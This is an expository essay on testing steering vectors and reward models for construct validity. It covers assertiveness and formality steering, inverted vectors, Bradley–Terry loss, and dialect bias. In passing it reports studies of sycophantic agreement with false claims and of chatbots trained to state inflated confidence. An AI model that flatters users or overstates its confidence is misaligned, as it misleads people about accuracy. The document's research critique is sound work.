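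The output score may not reveal the problem, because it comes from an automatic formality classifier that could reward greetings, complete sentences and business vocabulary whether or not they suit the task. Zhou and colleagues used the same classifier, and some of their examples scored as formal despite making little sense. They steered SEDD, a small diffusion model, towards formality, positive sentiment and sports at once. The classifier gave 67% for formality to a result containing the words "complete the third and 2nd all Mexico and scored a one goal", compared with 30% for a rambling but conversational passage generated without steering.

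Steering towards another trait can also raise formality. Zhou and colleagues made the small model SEDD's output more positive by raising selected features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of simpler components. With 50 features, positive sentiment rose from 29.0% to 88.5%, and formality rose from 57.7% to 94.5%. They chose to use 20 features and describe the interference at that number as modest, but SEDD's formality still reached 90.0%. In another small model, MDLM, 20 features raised formality by only about 2 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that positive sentiment and formality are naturally correlated. The classifier might also score positive wording as formal, and people would have to rate the outputs to check this.

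### Assertiveness: 645 texts and two clusters

Tsujimura and Tagade started from human ratings instead of generated contrasts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to predict the ratings of 645 texts from the assertiveness dataset, then recorded its activations for every text at all 16 layers. To reduce differences between the dataset's five sources, they computed source directions from differences in the sources' mean activations and removed those directions from the activations.

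They then ranked the texts by assertiveness and calculated how similar the activations were for each pair. They looked for the cutoff in this ranking where texts on opposite sides were least alike. It fell between 620 "low" texts and 25 "high" ones, and the separation was clearest at layers 5 and 6. They plotted the 25 high texts in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items close together, and saw two groups. They used ChatGPT summaries to help name one group "emotional" and the other "logical".

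The names match the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological theory in which people are persuaded either by evidence or by feelings and other superficial cues. But Tsujimura and Tagade had predicted a different division, between certainty and persuasion. They report that the logical group partly overlapped with expressions of certainty, which had little influence on the model's predictions. The emotional–logical division is therefore a hypothesis suggested by these texts and needs testing on others.

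### What 25 texts can support

The border may be partly accidental, because a search for the lowest average similarity favours small groups, whose averages vary most by chance. The model had also trained on at least about 515 of the texts, so some of the separation could come from ratings it had memorised. "Low" is a misleading name for the larger group, because the texts were in order of rating and 297 of the 322 above the median fell into it.

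Twenty-five texts give only a rough estimate of any direction. Suppose activations vary independently in 100 directions with a standard deviation of 1, and the true averages of the emotional and low texts are 3 units apart. If the developer estimates this difference from 12 emotional texts and 620 low ones, the estimate will have a cosine similarity of about 0.72 with the true direction. With 300 emotional texts, the cosine similarity would be about 0.97.

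Noise also makes two directions look more independent than they are. If the true emotional and logical directions had a cosine of 0.5, two estimates of this quality would have a cosine of only about 0.27. Tsujimura and Tagade describe the two components as orthogonal, but with so few texts, a low cosine would be weak evidence that the model represents them separately. The t-SNE map can't show this either, because t-SNE doesn't preserve angles and can produce groups even from random data.

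Steering one property can change another even when their directions are orthogonal. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found orthogonal representations of grammatical tense and aspect (whether an action is complete or ongoing), yet steering one often changed the other. A change at one layer passes through all the later layers, which can mix directions that were separate.

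The clusters could still reflect source, even after the researchers removed the source directions. Suppose the average news comment is calm but the most assertive ones are angry, while the average argument from the persuasion study is balanced but the most assertive ones are full of statistics. Removing the difference between the two averages would leave the anger and the statistics in place. The 25 high texts would then split by source, and "emotional" and "logical" would seem like good names for the clusters.

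Topic differences are another possible explanation, because removing source directions doesn't remove them within a source. Among a dozen texts, three or four about the same heated controversy could shift the average considerably. The simplest check is to list the source and topic of each of the 25 texts next to its cluster. A developer could also have ChatGPT name several random divisions of the same texts. If those names sounded equally convincing, the original names would not be evidence that the groups are real.

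When Tsujimura and Tagade added 25 low-assertiveness texts to the map, some fell into the emotional cluster but none into the logical one. The emotional cluster is therefore not specific to highly assertive writing. It might represent an informal register, for example.

### Removing the two vectors

Tsujimura and Tagade next removed each vector from the activations and measured how much worse the model predicted the human ratings. Removing the emotional vector increased the errors for low texts in general and for the emotional high texts. Removing the logical vector mainly affected the logical high texts. They conclude that the two components have distinct causal effects.

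The narrow effect of the logical vector is partly a result of how it was derived. It came from the logical texts, so their activations have a large component along it and change the most when it is removed. Deriving the vector from some texts and removing it from others would be a fairer test. The broad effect of the emotional vector could mean that it is central to assertiveness, or just that most texts have a large component along it, as they might along a direction for length or register. Removing random directions with the same variance would show how much damage to expect from any removal.

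The statistical evidence is also weak. They count a change as real if it exceeds the error bars, which show one standard error, but noise alone produces a change that large about 32% of the time. They compared two vectors across four groups of texts, so if the eight results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive from noise alone would be about 95%.

Even with better statistics, this experiment would show only which directions the model uses to predict a rating. Tsujimura and Tagade call these steering vectors, but they tested them on score prediction, not generated text. A direction that helps a model recognise an emotional argument might not make it write one, especially since they fine-tuned this model to output scores. To support a claim about steering, a researcher would add each vector to an ordinary chat model's activations while it answers questions, then have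 people rate the answers for assertiveness, emotion and use of evidence.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Even if a vector v passes that test and makes a model sound more assertive, Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that it need not be the model's own direction for assertiveness, because many other vectors would have the same effect. Their argument uses logits, the scores from which a model picks its next word. For a small strength α, adding αv to an activation changes the logits by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of each logit's sensitivity to each component of the activation. If there is a nonzero vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so steering with v + v₀ has approximately the same effect as steering with v.

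In a hypothetical model whose activations have three components and whose output depends only on the first two, steering with (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 5) has the same effect on the output, although the vectors' cosine similarity is only 0.20. When the vectors are used as probes, a text with the activation (0, 0, 1) scores 0 on the first and 5 on the second. If the third component records which forum a text came from, the second vector steers as well as the first but is a bad probe, because its scores depend partly on the forum.

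The argument has two main premises. The first is the linear approximation, which gets worse as the strength increases. The second is that some direction has no effect on the output, and because J changes with the prompt, this must be true of the same direction for every prompt. Such a direction may not exist, because a language model has far more logits than activation components, so J may not map any nonzero direction exactly to zero.

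To support the second premise, Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 200 prompts and found that they varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. Activations from 200 prompts can't vary in more than 199 dimensions anyway. The result shows where activations usually lie, but the researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that the directions in which activations barely vary are the same as those that don't affect the output.

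One of their own tests suggests that the directions they added substantially affected the model's output. In Qwen2.5-3B, the formality vector moved the logits by a distance of 43.7. Adding an orthogonal vector of equal length moved them by another 40.9, whereas a direction that the model ignored would not have moved them at all. They point out that replacing the formality vector with a random one moved the logits further, by 57.8, but we would expect a larger distance because the replacement removes one vector as well as adding another. If the two changes to the logits are at right angles, the distance should be √(43.7² + 40.9²) = 59.9, close to the 57.8 they measured.

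Their evidence about trait scores is better. Adding random orthogonal directions changed the average scores for five traits by only 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, although the logits clearly changed. Many different outputs can therefore get the same formality score. In another test, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave scores that differed by 0.19 standard deviations. The scores could also be this similar if neither vector changed sentiment, so each vector needs a comparison with no steering.

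A developer who only wants to control the output can ignore this ambiguity, but it matters if they also use the vector as a probe or claim to have found where the model represents formality. Any part of the vector that affects the output but doesn't belong to the trait, such as the email format, is the more serious problem for construct validity.

### Vectors that steer the wrong way

A direction that works well as a probe can even have the opposite effect when used for steering. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) examines vectors computed as mean differences in the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between word positions. Some of these vectors separated texts with a concept from texts without it very well, yet adding them consistently suppressed the concept. The paper reports such inverted vectors in three models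 and for five concepts, including corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction.

A thermostat shows how this can happen. The temperature at its sensor closely tracks the room's, but warming the sensor with a hand switches the heating off and makes the room colder. Later parts of a language model might respond to a head's output in a similar way. Torop and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism, but they found that inverted vectors shift the activations of later heads as if the concept were absent. They used this shift to decide when to reverse a vector's sign, which improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

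A developer should try both signs of a steering vector, because it can be inverted even when the labels are correct. They should choose the layer by its effect on the output, since high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that steering will work.

A vector can also work on average and fail on many individual texts. Torop and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 3% to 50% of examples, depending on the model, dataset and layer. If a vector raises assertiveness by 2 points in 60% of answers and lowers it by 1 point in the rest, the average gain is 0.8 points, and a developer who reports only that average leaves out the 40% of answers that became less assertive.

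*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looks for ways to predict from the training data how reliably a vector will steer. It covers 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2 7B Chat. For each training pair, Braun took the difference between the two activations and compared its direction with that of the final vector. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed the same way, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector.

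These checks are useful for detecting noise, but a confounded dataset can pass them more easily than a clean one. Suppose each pair's difference contains a trait component of length 1 and random noise of length 2. The cosine between that difference and the average direction will be about 0.45. If every pair also contrasts an email with a text message, adding a component of length 2, the cosine rises to about 0.75. The vector will probably steer more reliably too, but its main effect will be to make the output more like an email.

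### Testing where nothing needs to change

One way to expose such a vector is to apply it where the model already does well. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) tested a vector that seemed to fix a logical error. Llama 3.2 1B had to say whether a statement followed from a premise ("entailment") or conflicted with it ("contradiction"), and it answered "entailment" every time. That answer was right when the premise was "Alice is a friend of Bob" and the statement was "Bob is a friend of Alice", but wrong when the statement was that Alice is married to herself.

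The researchers computed the vector from activations on items the model got right and items it got wrong. Nearly all the items it got right were entailments and nearly all those it got wrong were contradictions, so the vector could have captured the difference between the labels instead of better reasoning. When they applied it only to the rules the model had failed, accuracy rose to 100%. They then applied it to 500 items from rules the model had already mastered, and accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now labelled 298 of the entailments as contradictions.

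Other experiments support the explanation that the vector mostly changes the label. The vector produced the full improvement when added only at the final answer and none when added only during the preceding reasoning. Adding a constant to the logits of the label words matched the vector's accuracy on three other reasoning tests.

Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restored the contradictions without damaging the entailments, but one of their tables shows 100% accuracy on the full benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they used. If the table is right, a weaker vector avoided the damage, and the 40.4% reflects a problem with the strength rather than the direction. The vector's sign is also odd, because their formula subtracts the failures from the successes, which should push the model towards "entailment". Either the vector is inverted, as some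 of Torop and colleagues' were, or the formula leaves out a change of sign.

The exact numbers don't carry over to traits. Assertiveness has no single answer word for a vector to switch, and no answer key. But a trait vector can still succeed crudely by making a family of words more likely everywhere, such as "certainly" and "undoubtedly". The same kind of test would reveal this, as in these invented cases:

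| Purpose of the vector | Prompt that needs no change | Sign of a crude vector |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hedges about settled facts | "Will it rain here a year from today?" | A confident forecast |
| Warmer replies to people in distress | "Do I take this tablet before breakfast?" | Condolences |
| Fewer insults | A friendly message to rewrite, in AAE | A version in mainstream English |

People need to judge these outputs, because a classifier trained on confounded labels may reward the crude change. The developer can also compare the steered text with text generated by raising the logits of a short list of confident words by a constant. If raters find both texts equally assertive, the vector may do little more than change the vocabulary.

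### Other tasks, prompts and personas

A vector that passes on one task may fail on another. When Subbiah and colleagues moved their vectors from short questions to emails and summaries, more traits weakened in summaries than in emails. They suggest that a strong style is less natural in summaries, which are usually impersonal. Second-person narration transferred poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet became much stronger. The judge also changed in these comparisons, so a developer who repeats them should keep the same raters for both tasks.

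Braun compared seven types of training prompt for the same behaviours. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard to steer with the others. A low cosine similarity between two vectors is therefore not enough to show that they control different traits.

The persona, or role, that a system prompt gives a model could change both a vector's direction and its effect. Von Klinski and colleagues tested deception probes and found that the "Did you lie?" probe failed when honest and false answers came from the same role. Vectors built by telling a model to be assertive or hesitant could similarly capture the role the model was given.

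To test whether an assertiveness vector derived under one persona works on another, a developer could derive one vector while the model plays a cautious doctor and another while it plays a salesperson, then try each vector on both personas. Raters should compare each steered answer with the same persona's unsteered answer, because the salesperson will probably sound more assertive even without steering. If the doctor's vector raises the doctor's ratings by 2 points but the salesperson's by only half a point, the developer should report both figures and tune the steering strength separately for each persona.

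## Training and checking a reward model on human preferences

A developer can stop using a steering vector that fails its tests, but the effects of a faulty reward model are harder to undo once a chatbot has trained on its scores. Annotators usually choose between two answers without giving a reason, so developers have to fit the reward model to those choices without knowing which traits influenced them.

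### From choices to scores

Developers usually connect choices to scores with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the odds of an annotator choosing answer a over answer b are exp(r(a)) to exp(r(b)). The probability of choosing a is therefore

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

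The reward model R is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the training loss as the average of −log σ(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)) over all the choices. Suppose that a share p of annotators choose response a over response b for prompt x, and let D be the gap R(x, a) − R(x, b). The average loss for this pair is −p log σ(D) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(D)), and its slope with respect to D is σ(D) − p. The loss is lowest when σ(D) = p, so the reward model learns the gap that reproduces the share of annotators who choose a.

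The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the loss, so comparing scores across prompts can be misleading.

### Several traits in one choice

Suppose annotators value helpfulness plus 0.5 times assertiveness, and they compare a hedged answer with an assertive one. The hedged answer is 0.4 higher on helpfulness but 1 lower on assertiveness. The assertive answer's advantage is −0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, so annotators prefer it σ(0.1) = 52.5% of the time. If they valued only helpfulness, they would prefer it σ(−0.4) = 40.1% of the time.

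The reward model learns a gap of 0.1 in favour of the assertive answer, even though that answer is less helpful. It would learn the same gap if the assertive answer were slightly more helpful and nobody cared about tone. Disagreement among annotators could also produce almost the same gap. If half of them ignored assertiveness and the other half gave it a weight of 1, the assertive answer would win 40.1% of the time in the first group and 64.6% in the second, for an average of 52.3%. The reward model would then represent preferences that no annotator had.

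Training a chatbot on the reward can magnify a preference as small as a 52.5% win rate. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. With a standard penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the two answers were equally likely at first and β is 0.05, the trained chatbot will give the assertive answer σ(0.1/0.05) = 88% of the time.

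To find out how much assertiveness matters, a developer can have separate raters score both traits and fit the choices to σ(a × helpfulness gap + b × assertiveness gap). If both gaps have a standard deviation of 1, about 600 comparisons would estimate b with a standard error of roughly 0.1. The error would rise to about 0.14 if the two gaps correlated 0.68, because fewer pairs would separate the traits. The check fails if raters already give assertive answers extra credit for helpfulness, because b could then come out near zero.

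### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone affects judgements of accuracy. They first had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error and another group rate the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, mostly written by four language models. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and much more than factual errors did.

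Noise in the labels could explain part of that difference, because unreliable labels usually weaken a measured effect. Agreement was 0.64 for whether a text contained factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement. The crowdworkers' error labels also showed a halo effect. When Hosking and colleagues paired an answer with the wrong prompt, crowdworkers marked it as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

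For the main experiment, the researchers gave five models hidden instructions that changed the style of their answers. One asked for a less assertive style that was cautious, defensive and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", and another for a more assertive style that was authoritative and persuasive. Two others asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers checked the resulting 1,500 answers for errors, and the three researchers checked a subset themselves as an expert standard. The table shows how many answers each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

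| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Less assertive | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| More assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found fewer errors in the more assertive answers than in the less assertive ones, while the researchers found more. The gap between the two groups was 5.4 percentage points for the less assertive style and 22.3 for the more assertive one. But the researchers' percentages imply that they checked only 48 to 60 answers per style, so the difference of about 17 points between those gaps has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. This is fairly good evidence that the gap is wider for more assertive answers, but not of how much wider. The researchers also knew the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

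The instructions changed more than tone. The instruction to be less assertive raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. A tighter test would keep every claim and change only how confidently it is worded, for example from "this might be the cause" to "this is certainly the cause".

Ratings of assertiveness correlated 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. But the annotators' form called the trait "Persuasiveness" and asked, "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" A good answer is often persuasive because it gives good reasons, so part of the correlation may have nothing to do with a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues say the direction of causation is unclear.

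Annotators could reward assertiveness for two reasons. Some may like a confident tone, while others may want only accuracy but miss errors in confident answers. The reward model would learn the same preference from both groups, but only the second group would choose differently if each answer came with a reliable fact-check.

Training on preferences may also make chatbots more assertive, but this is less certain. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models of the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

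### Stated confidence and length

A developer can also test the reward model directly. Leng and colleagues took answers from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer, and added a line such as "Confidence: 2" to the end. They made two versions of each answer, identical except that one had a random low score (0 to 3) and the other a random high score (7 to 10). The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward, even when the answer was the worse one of its pair.

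These are minimal pairs, so neither the quality of the answer nor its length can explain the result. It is less clear why the number affected the reward. The prompt's instruction was to rate confidence in the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness", so the reward models could have treated a 9 as evidence of a good answer. The bias was weaker without that prompt, which fits this explanation. Reward models might also favour larger numbers in general. Adding "Difficulty: 9" and "Difficulty: 2" to the same answers would test that. The result also may not apply to assertive prose, which rarely contains a numerical score.

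Leng and colleagues then tested whether the bias affects a chatbot. They trained Llama 3 8B twice on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score, once with the original reward model and once with a version they had trained further to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. On a set of common-sense questions, the average gap between the chatbot's stated confidence and its accuracy was 22.2 percentage points with the original reward model and 12.1 with the corrected one. Accuracy was almost the same (77.5% and 77.1%), so the reward model seems to have caused much of the overconfidence. However, the correction rewards confidence in whichever answer annotators chose, so it would reinforce a confident falsehood if they chose one, as Hosking and colleagues' results suggest they sometimes would.

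Length is the best-known shortcut in reward models. Hosking and colleagues (2023) found that people rated longer answers higher in quality, up to the point where repetition became a problem. Researchers were studying the same pattern in reward models that year, and *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) still lists length among the known spurious correlations in reward models. A preference for length isn't always a mistake, since a longer answer may explain more. The developer can test for the shortcut by padding an answer with sentences that add no information and seeing whether its reward rises.

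### Seventeen reward models and two dialects

Mire and colleagues tested how 17 reward models treat African American English (AAE). They removed programming questions from RewardBench, which left 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used a program to translate the prompts and answers into AAE. Ten of its rules changed grammar, for example by dropping "is", and ten changed spelling to reflect pronunciation.

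A reward model is accurate on a pair if it gives the better answer the higher score. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated pairs, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One example was a request for the PIN of a partner's phone. One reward model correctly gave the refusal the higher score when the prompt was in mainstream English, but gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

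The accuracy test assumes that translation does not change which answer is better. Some of RewardBench's labels also come from assuming that a stronger model's answer is better than a weaker one's, so the test only partly measures agreement with people.

Mire and colleagues next compared the scores of matched texts in the two dialects. Besides the translated answers, they used 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly AAE tweets and their rewrites in mainstream English. The effect size, d, is the average difference in score in standard deviations, and a positive value means mainstream English scored higher.

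| | Machine-translated pairs | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Answers in mainstream English | Tweets and other texts in AAE |
| Altered version | AAE, by rules | Mainstream English, by people |
| Range of d | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Models favouring mainstream English | 17 | 6 |
| Models favouring AAE | 0 | 9 |
| No clear preference | 0 | 2 |

If both tests measured the same dialect bias, a model with a strong bias on one should have a strong bias on the other. Across the 17 models, the two sets of effect sizes have a correlation of only about 0.22. SOLAR, for example, favoured mainstream English on the translated pairs (0.47) and AAE on the human-written ones (−0.65). With so few models, the true correlation could be considerably higher, but the published figures provide little evidence that the tests measure the same bias.

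### Unnatural translations

The reward models may have penalised awkward text rather than African American English (AAE). Linguistics students who speak AAE had checked the spelling rules in an earlier study. They rated the translations 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One translated answer spells "upload" as "uploat", which a reward model could reasonably score as a typing error. Typing errors could also lower accuracy on the translated pairs even if the model had no bias against the dialect.

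The dialect scores partly support this explanation. Mire and colleagues ran Blodgett and colleagues' dialect estimator on all the texts. Translation raised the average AAE score of the better answers only from 0.06 to 0.10, while the human-written pairs averaged 0.19 in mainstream English and 0.39 in AAE. The human-written pairs therefore differed more in dialect score but showed a smaller and less consistent effect on reward. This evidence is limited because the estimator learned from the vocabulary of tweets and may miss changes in grammar.

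The direction of rewriting could also explain why the two tests disagree. The mainstream text is the original in the translated pairs, but the AAE text is the original in most of the human-written pairs. A reward model that scored originals higher than rewrites, whatever their dialect, would seem to favour mainstream English on the translated pairs and AAE on the human-written ones.

But the human-written pairs don't show conclusively whether the reward model is biased against AAE, because tweets are unlike chatbot answers and Mire and colleagues had to score them with an empty prompt. A more conclusive test would need AAE speakers to write natural answers to the RewardBench prompts. The developer should also compare the original answers with paraphrases in mainstream English and with versions containing random typing errors. If typing errors lower the reward as much as the AAE translations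 do, the translated test provides little evidence of dialect bias.

Mire and colleagues also varied the dialect of the prompt. Even when the prompt had been translated into AAE, all 17 reward models scored mainstream answers higher than answers translated into AAE, with effect sizes between 0.34 and 0.85. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer AAE speakers in mainstream English. Whether that is a fault depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that wrote in AAE less trustworthy and less suited to its role than a mainstream one. Some AAE speakers may therefore prefer mainstream answers, but they would not want a less helpful answer because they wrote in AAE.

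### Changing only the question

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang tested ten newer reward models on 1,200 reasoning questions, each written in both AAE and mainstream English. The answer was identical in both versions, so an awkward translation of the answer could not affect the result. Eight of the ten models had a statistically significant difference in average score, but five gave higher scores when the question was in mainstream English and three when it was in AAE.

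The direction also depended on the topic. In the table, positive numbers mean that the answer scored higher after the mainstream question.

| Type of question | Average difference in reward |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All these effects are small, at most 0.25 standard deviations, and Yang concludes that they don't amount to a uniform penalty on AAE.

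The Bradley–Terry loss is a reason to interpret Yang's result even more cautiously. Yang compared scores across two versions of a question, but the loss constrains only the differences between scores for answers to the same question. A reward model could add 0.43 to the score of every answer to the mainstream version of an algorithm question without changing which answer scores higher. The chatbot can't choose the user's dialect, so such an offset would have little effect on its answers. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test avoids this problem because it compares two answers to the same prompt.

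Yang also used the reward models to score individual words and word fragments as answers to a fixed prompt, "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Those that appeared only in the AAE texts scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on average than those that appeared only in the mainstream texts. They scored higher in nine of the ten reward models. This is some evidence against the idea that reward models penalise AAE vocabulary wherever it appears.

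However, the words differ in more than dialect. Yang's examples include "wanna" and "lil" for the non-standard dialects, and "Calculate" and "regardless" for mainstream English. None is a sensible answer to the question, and a reward model might score "lil" above "Calculate" because "lil" sounds friendlier. Using matched words, such as "wanna" and "want", would make dialect less confounded with register.

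### Human labels or pretraining

Neither study shows that biased human choices caused these results. Mire and colleagues did not examine how annotators choose between AAE and mainstream answers, and Yang did no training, so could not identify the stage at which a preference arose. Annotators who penalise AAE when labelling toxicity might also do so when comparing answers, but this would need to be tested separately.

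The preference datasets may contain too little African American English (AAE) for a reward model to learn much about it. Mire and colleagues sampled up to 30,000 examples from each public dataset behind their reward models, and the average AAE scores were consistently low. Suppose the reward includes a term k·z, where z is 1 for an answer in AAE and 0 otherwise. For one choice, the slope of the loss with respect to k is −(1 − σ(D))·Δz, where D and Δz are the differences in reward and in z, chosen answer minus rejected. If both answers are in mainstream English, Δz is 0 and the choice has no direct effect on k.

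Labels could still have an indirect effect. Annotators who prefer correct spelling would teach the reward model to penalise misspellings, and it might extend that penalty to the spellings of AAE. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely contain stated confidence scores, so annotators probably did not teach the preference for "Confidence: 9" directly. The reward models may have extended a preference for confident prose to high confidence scores, or acquired the preference for high scores in pretraining, when a language model first learns from large amounts of text.

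*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) provides direct evidence that pretraining affects other preferences. It compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma and traces differences in the values they favour back to the pretrained models. The researchers also trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and quantity of the preference data, and reproduced the inherited biases. The study concerns values expressed in words rather than dialect, so it makes it plausible that dialect bias also comes from pretraining but doesn't establish this.

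Two of Yang's reward models, both from the research institute Ai2, favoured different dialects. The one that started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B favoured mainstream questions by 0.41, while the one that started from the version trained to follow instructions favoured AAE questions by 0.19. If Ai2 used the same preference data for both, the labels alone can't explain the difference. But these scores are also comparisons across questions, so the reversal may be only a change in an arbitrary offset.

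An experiment that separates the two causes would vary both the labels and the starting model. Two groups of annotators, one of them made up of AAE speakers, would choose between the same answers, including natural ones in AAE. The developer would train a reward model on each set of choices from each of two pretrained models, then measure how much reward an answer loses when only its dialect changes from mainstream English to AAE. The results might look like these invented ones:

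| Starting model | General annotators | AAE speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The choice of annotators changes the penalty by 0.25 in both rows, and the choice of starting model changes it by 0.20 in both columns. New labels would therefore reduce the penalty for either model, but model B would still have a penalty of 0.25. Differences in Bradley–Terry scores are log-odds, so with that penalty, the AAE answer in a pair of equally good answers would win only σ(−0.25) = 44% of the time.

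## Repairing the dataset and the control

A bias can come from the labels or from the underlying model, so a developer may have to repair both the data and the control. It makes sense to repair the data first, because doing so improves every probe, steering vector and reward model built from it.

### Crossing the trait with other attributes

A crossed design includes every combination of the trait and the attributes correlated with it. Suppose a dataset has 500 toxic texts, 250 of them in AAE, and 500 harmless texts, 50 of them in AAE. The developer could cut each combination down to 50 texts, the size of the smallest, but would lose 800 of the 1,000. Replacing 200 harmless mainstream texts with 200 newly collected harmless AAE texts would leave 250 texts in each combination. The number of combinations grows quickly with more attributes, and two levels of toxicity, two dialects, two registers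 and five topics already make 40.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used a crossed design to separate agreement from praise. Using arithmetic problems and simple facts, they independently varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the reply praised the user. They kept only questions that the model could answer correctly by itself, so that ignorance would not count as sycophancy. They computed difference-of-means vectors for agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise. In Qwen3-30B, steering with the false-agreement vector changed agreement with false claims by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers. The largest change in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point.

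This is good evidence that agreement and praise are separable, but weaker evidence that the two types of agreement are. Before steering, the model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so even a vector for agreement in general would have raised agreement only with false claims.

The geometry doesn't settle the question either. Suppose the model has one direction, a, for agreeing and an orthogonal one, c, for the claim being true. If all four combinations are equally common, the false-agreement vector is proportional to a − c and the true-agreement vector to a + c. Their cosine is (|a|² − |c|²)/(|a|² + |c|²), which is zero when a and c have equal lengths. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.99 in early layers and 0.07 at layer 25. A single agreement direction and a truth signal that grows across layers would explain this drop. Their test on common misconceptions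 is more informative, because the unsteered model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers. In that test, the false-agreement vector changed its target behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed any other.

Crossing removes only the confounds that the developer thought to cross, and it leaves biased labels in place. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows that a dataset can be balanced for every word and still contain a shortcut. In its example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can memorise the four phrases and then misclassify "not very good". Balancing every combination of words would remove the shortcut, but it would also remove everything the model could learn from.

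### Writing minimal pairs

Minimal pairs give tighter control than a crossed collection of unrelated texts, but somebody has to write them. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) started from real tweets in AAE to keep the AAE side natural. A language model translated each tweet into mainstream English and then back into AAE, which produced 17,479 sets of three texts.

Three native speakers of AAE checked 2,000 sets. In 91.3% of cases, all three gave the same answer about whether the meaning matched, and in 79.6% they gave the same answer about whether the back-translation sounded natural. These percentages include cases where all three agreed that a text had failed, so a developer who reuses the pairs should filter them by the speakers' actual answers.

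The back-translation is useful as a control. Among posts where Llama 3.1 70B gave the original AAE post and its back-translation the same sentiment label, it gave the mainstream version a different label 48% of the time. But the model was erratic in general. When the original and its mainstream translation got the same label, the back-translation got a different one about 41% of the time. For Gemma 3, the corresponding figures were 13% and less than 1%, so dialect is a much more likely cause of its disagreements.

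Applying fixed rules takes less work than translation, but errors accumulate when several rules change the same text. Mire and colleagues found that AAE speakers accepted the output of each grammar rule at least 91.4% of the time. If ten such rules applied to one text and their errors were independent, as few as 41% of texts would be free of mistakes (0.914¹⁰). Speakers therefore need to check whole texts as well as individual rules.

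Running a model repeatedly on the same pairs doesn't make up for having too few of them. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) collected 144,402 responses from 19 models, but used only 35 pairs of texts. Its main test correctly averaged the responses for each text first, so the sample sizes were 15 introductions and 20 messages.

Pairs are also safer for testing than for training. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, studied training texts that people had edited just enough to reverse the label, for example from sexist to harmless. On posts containing gendered words, adding the edited texts reduced the share of sexist posts a classifier missed from 64% to 33%, but raised its false-positive rate from 16% to 37%. False positives increased in seven of the eight comparisons.

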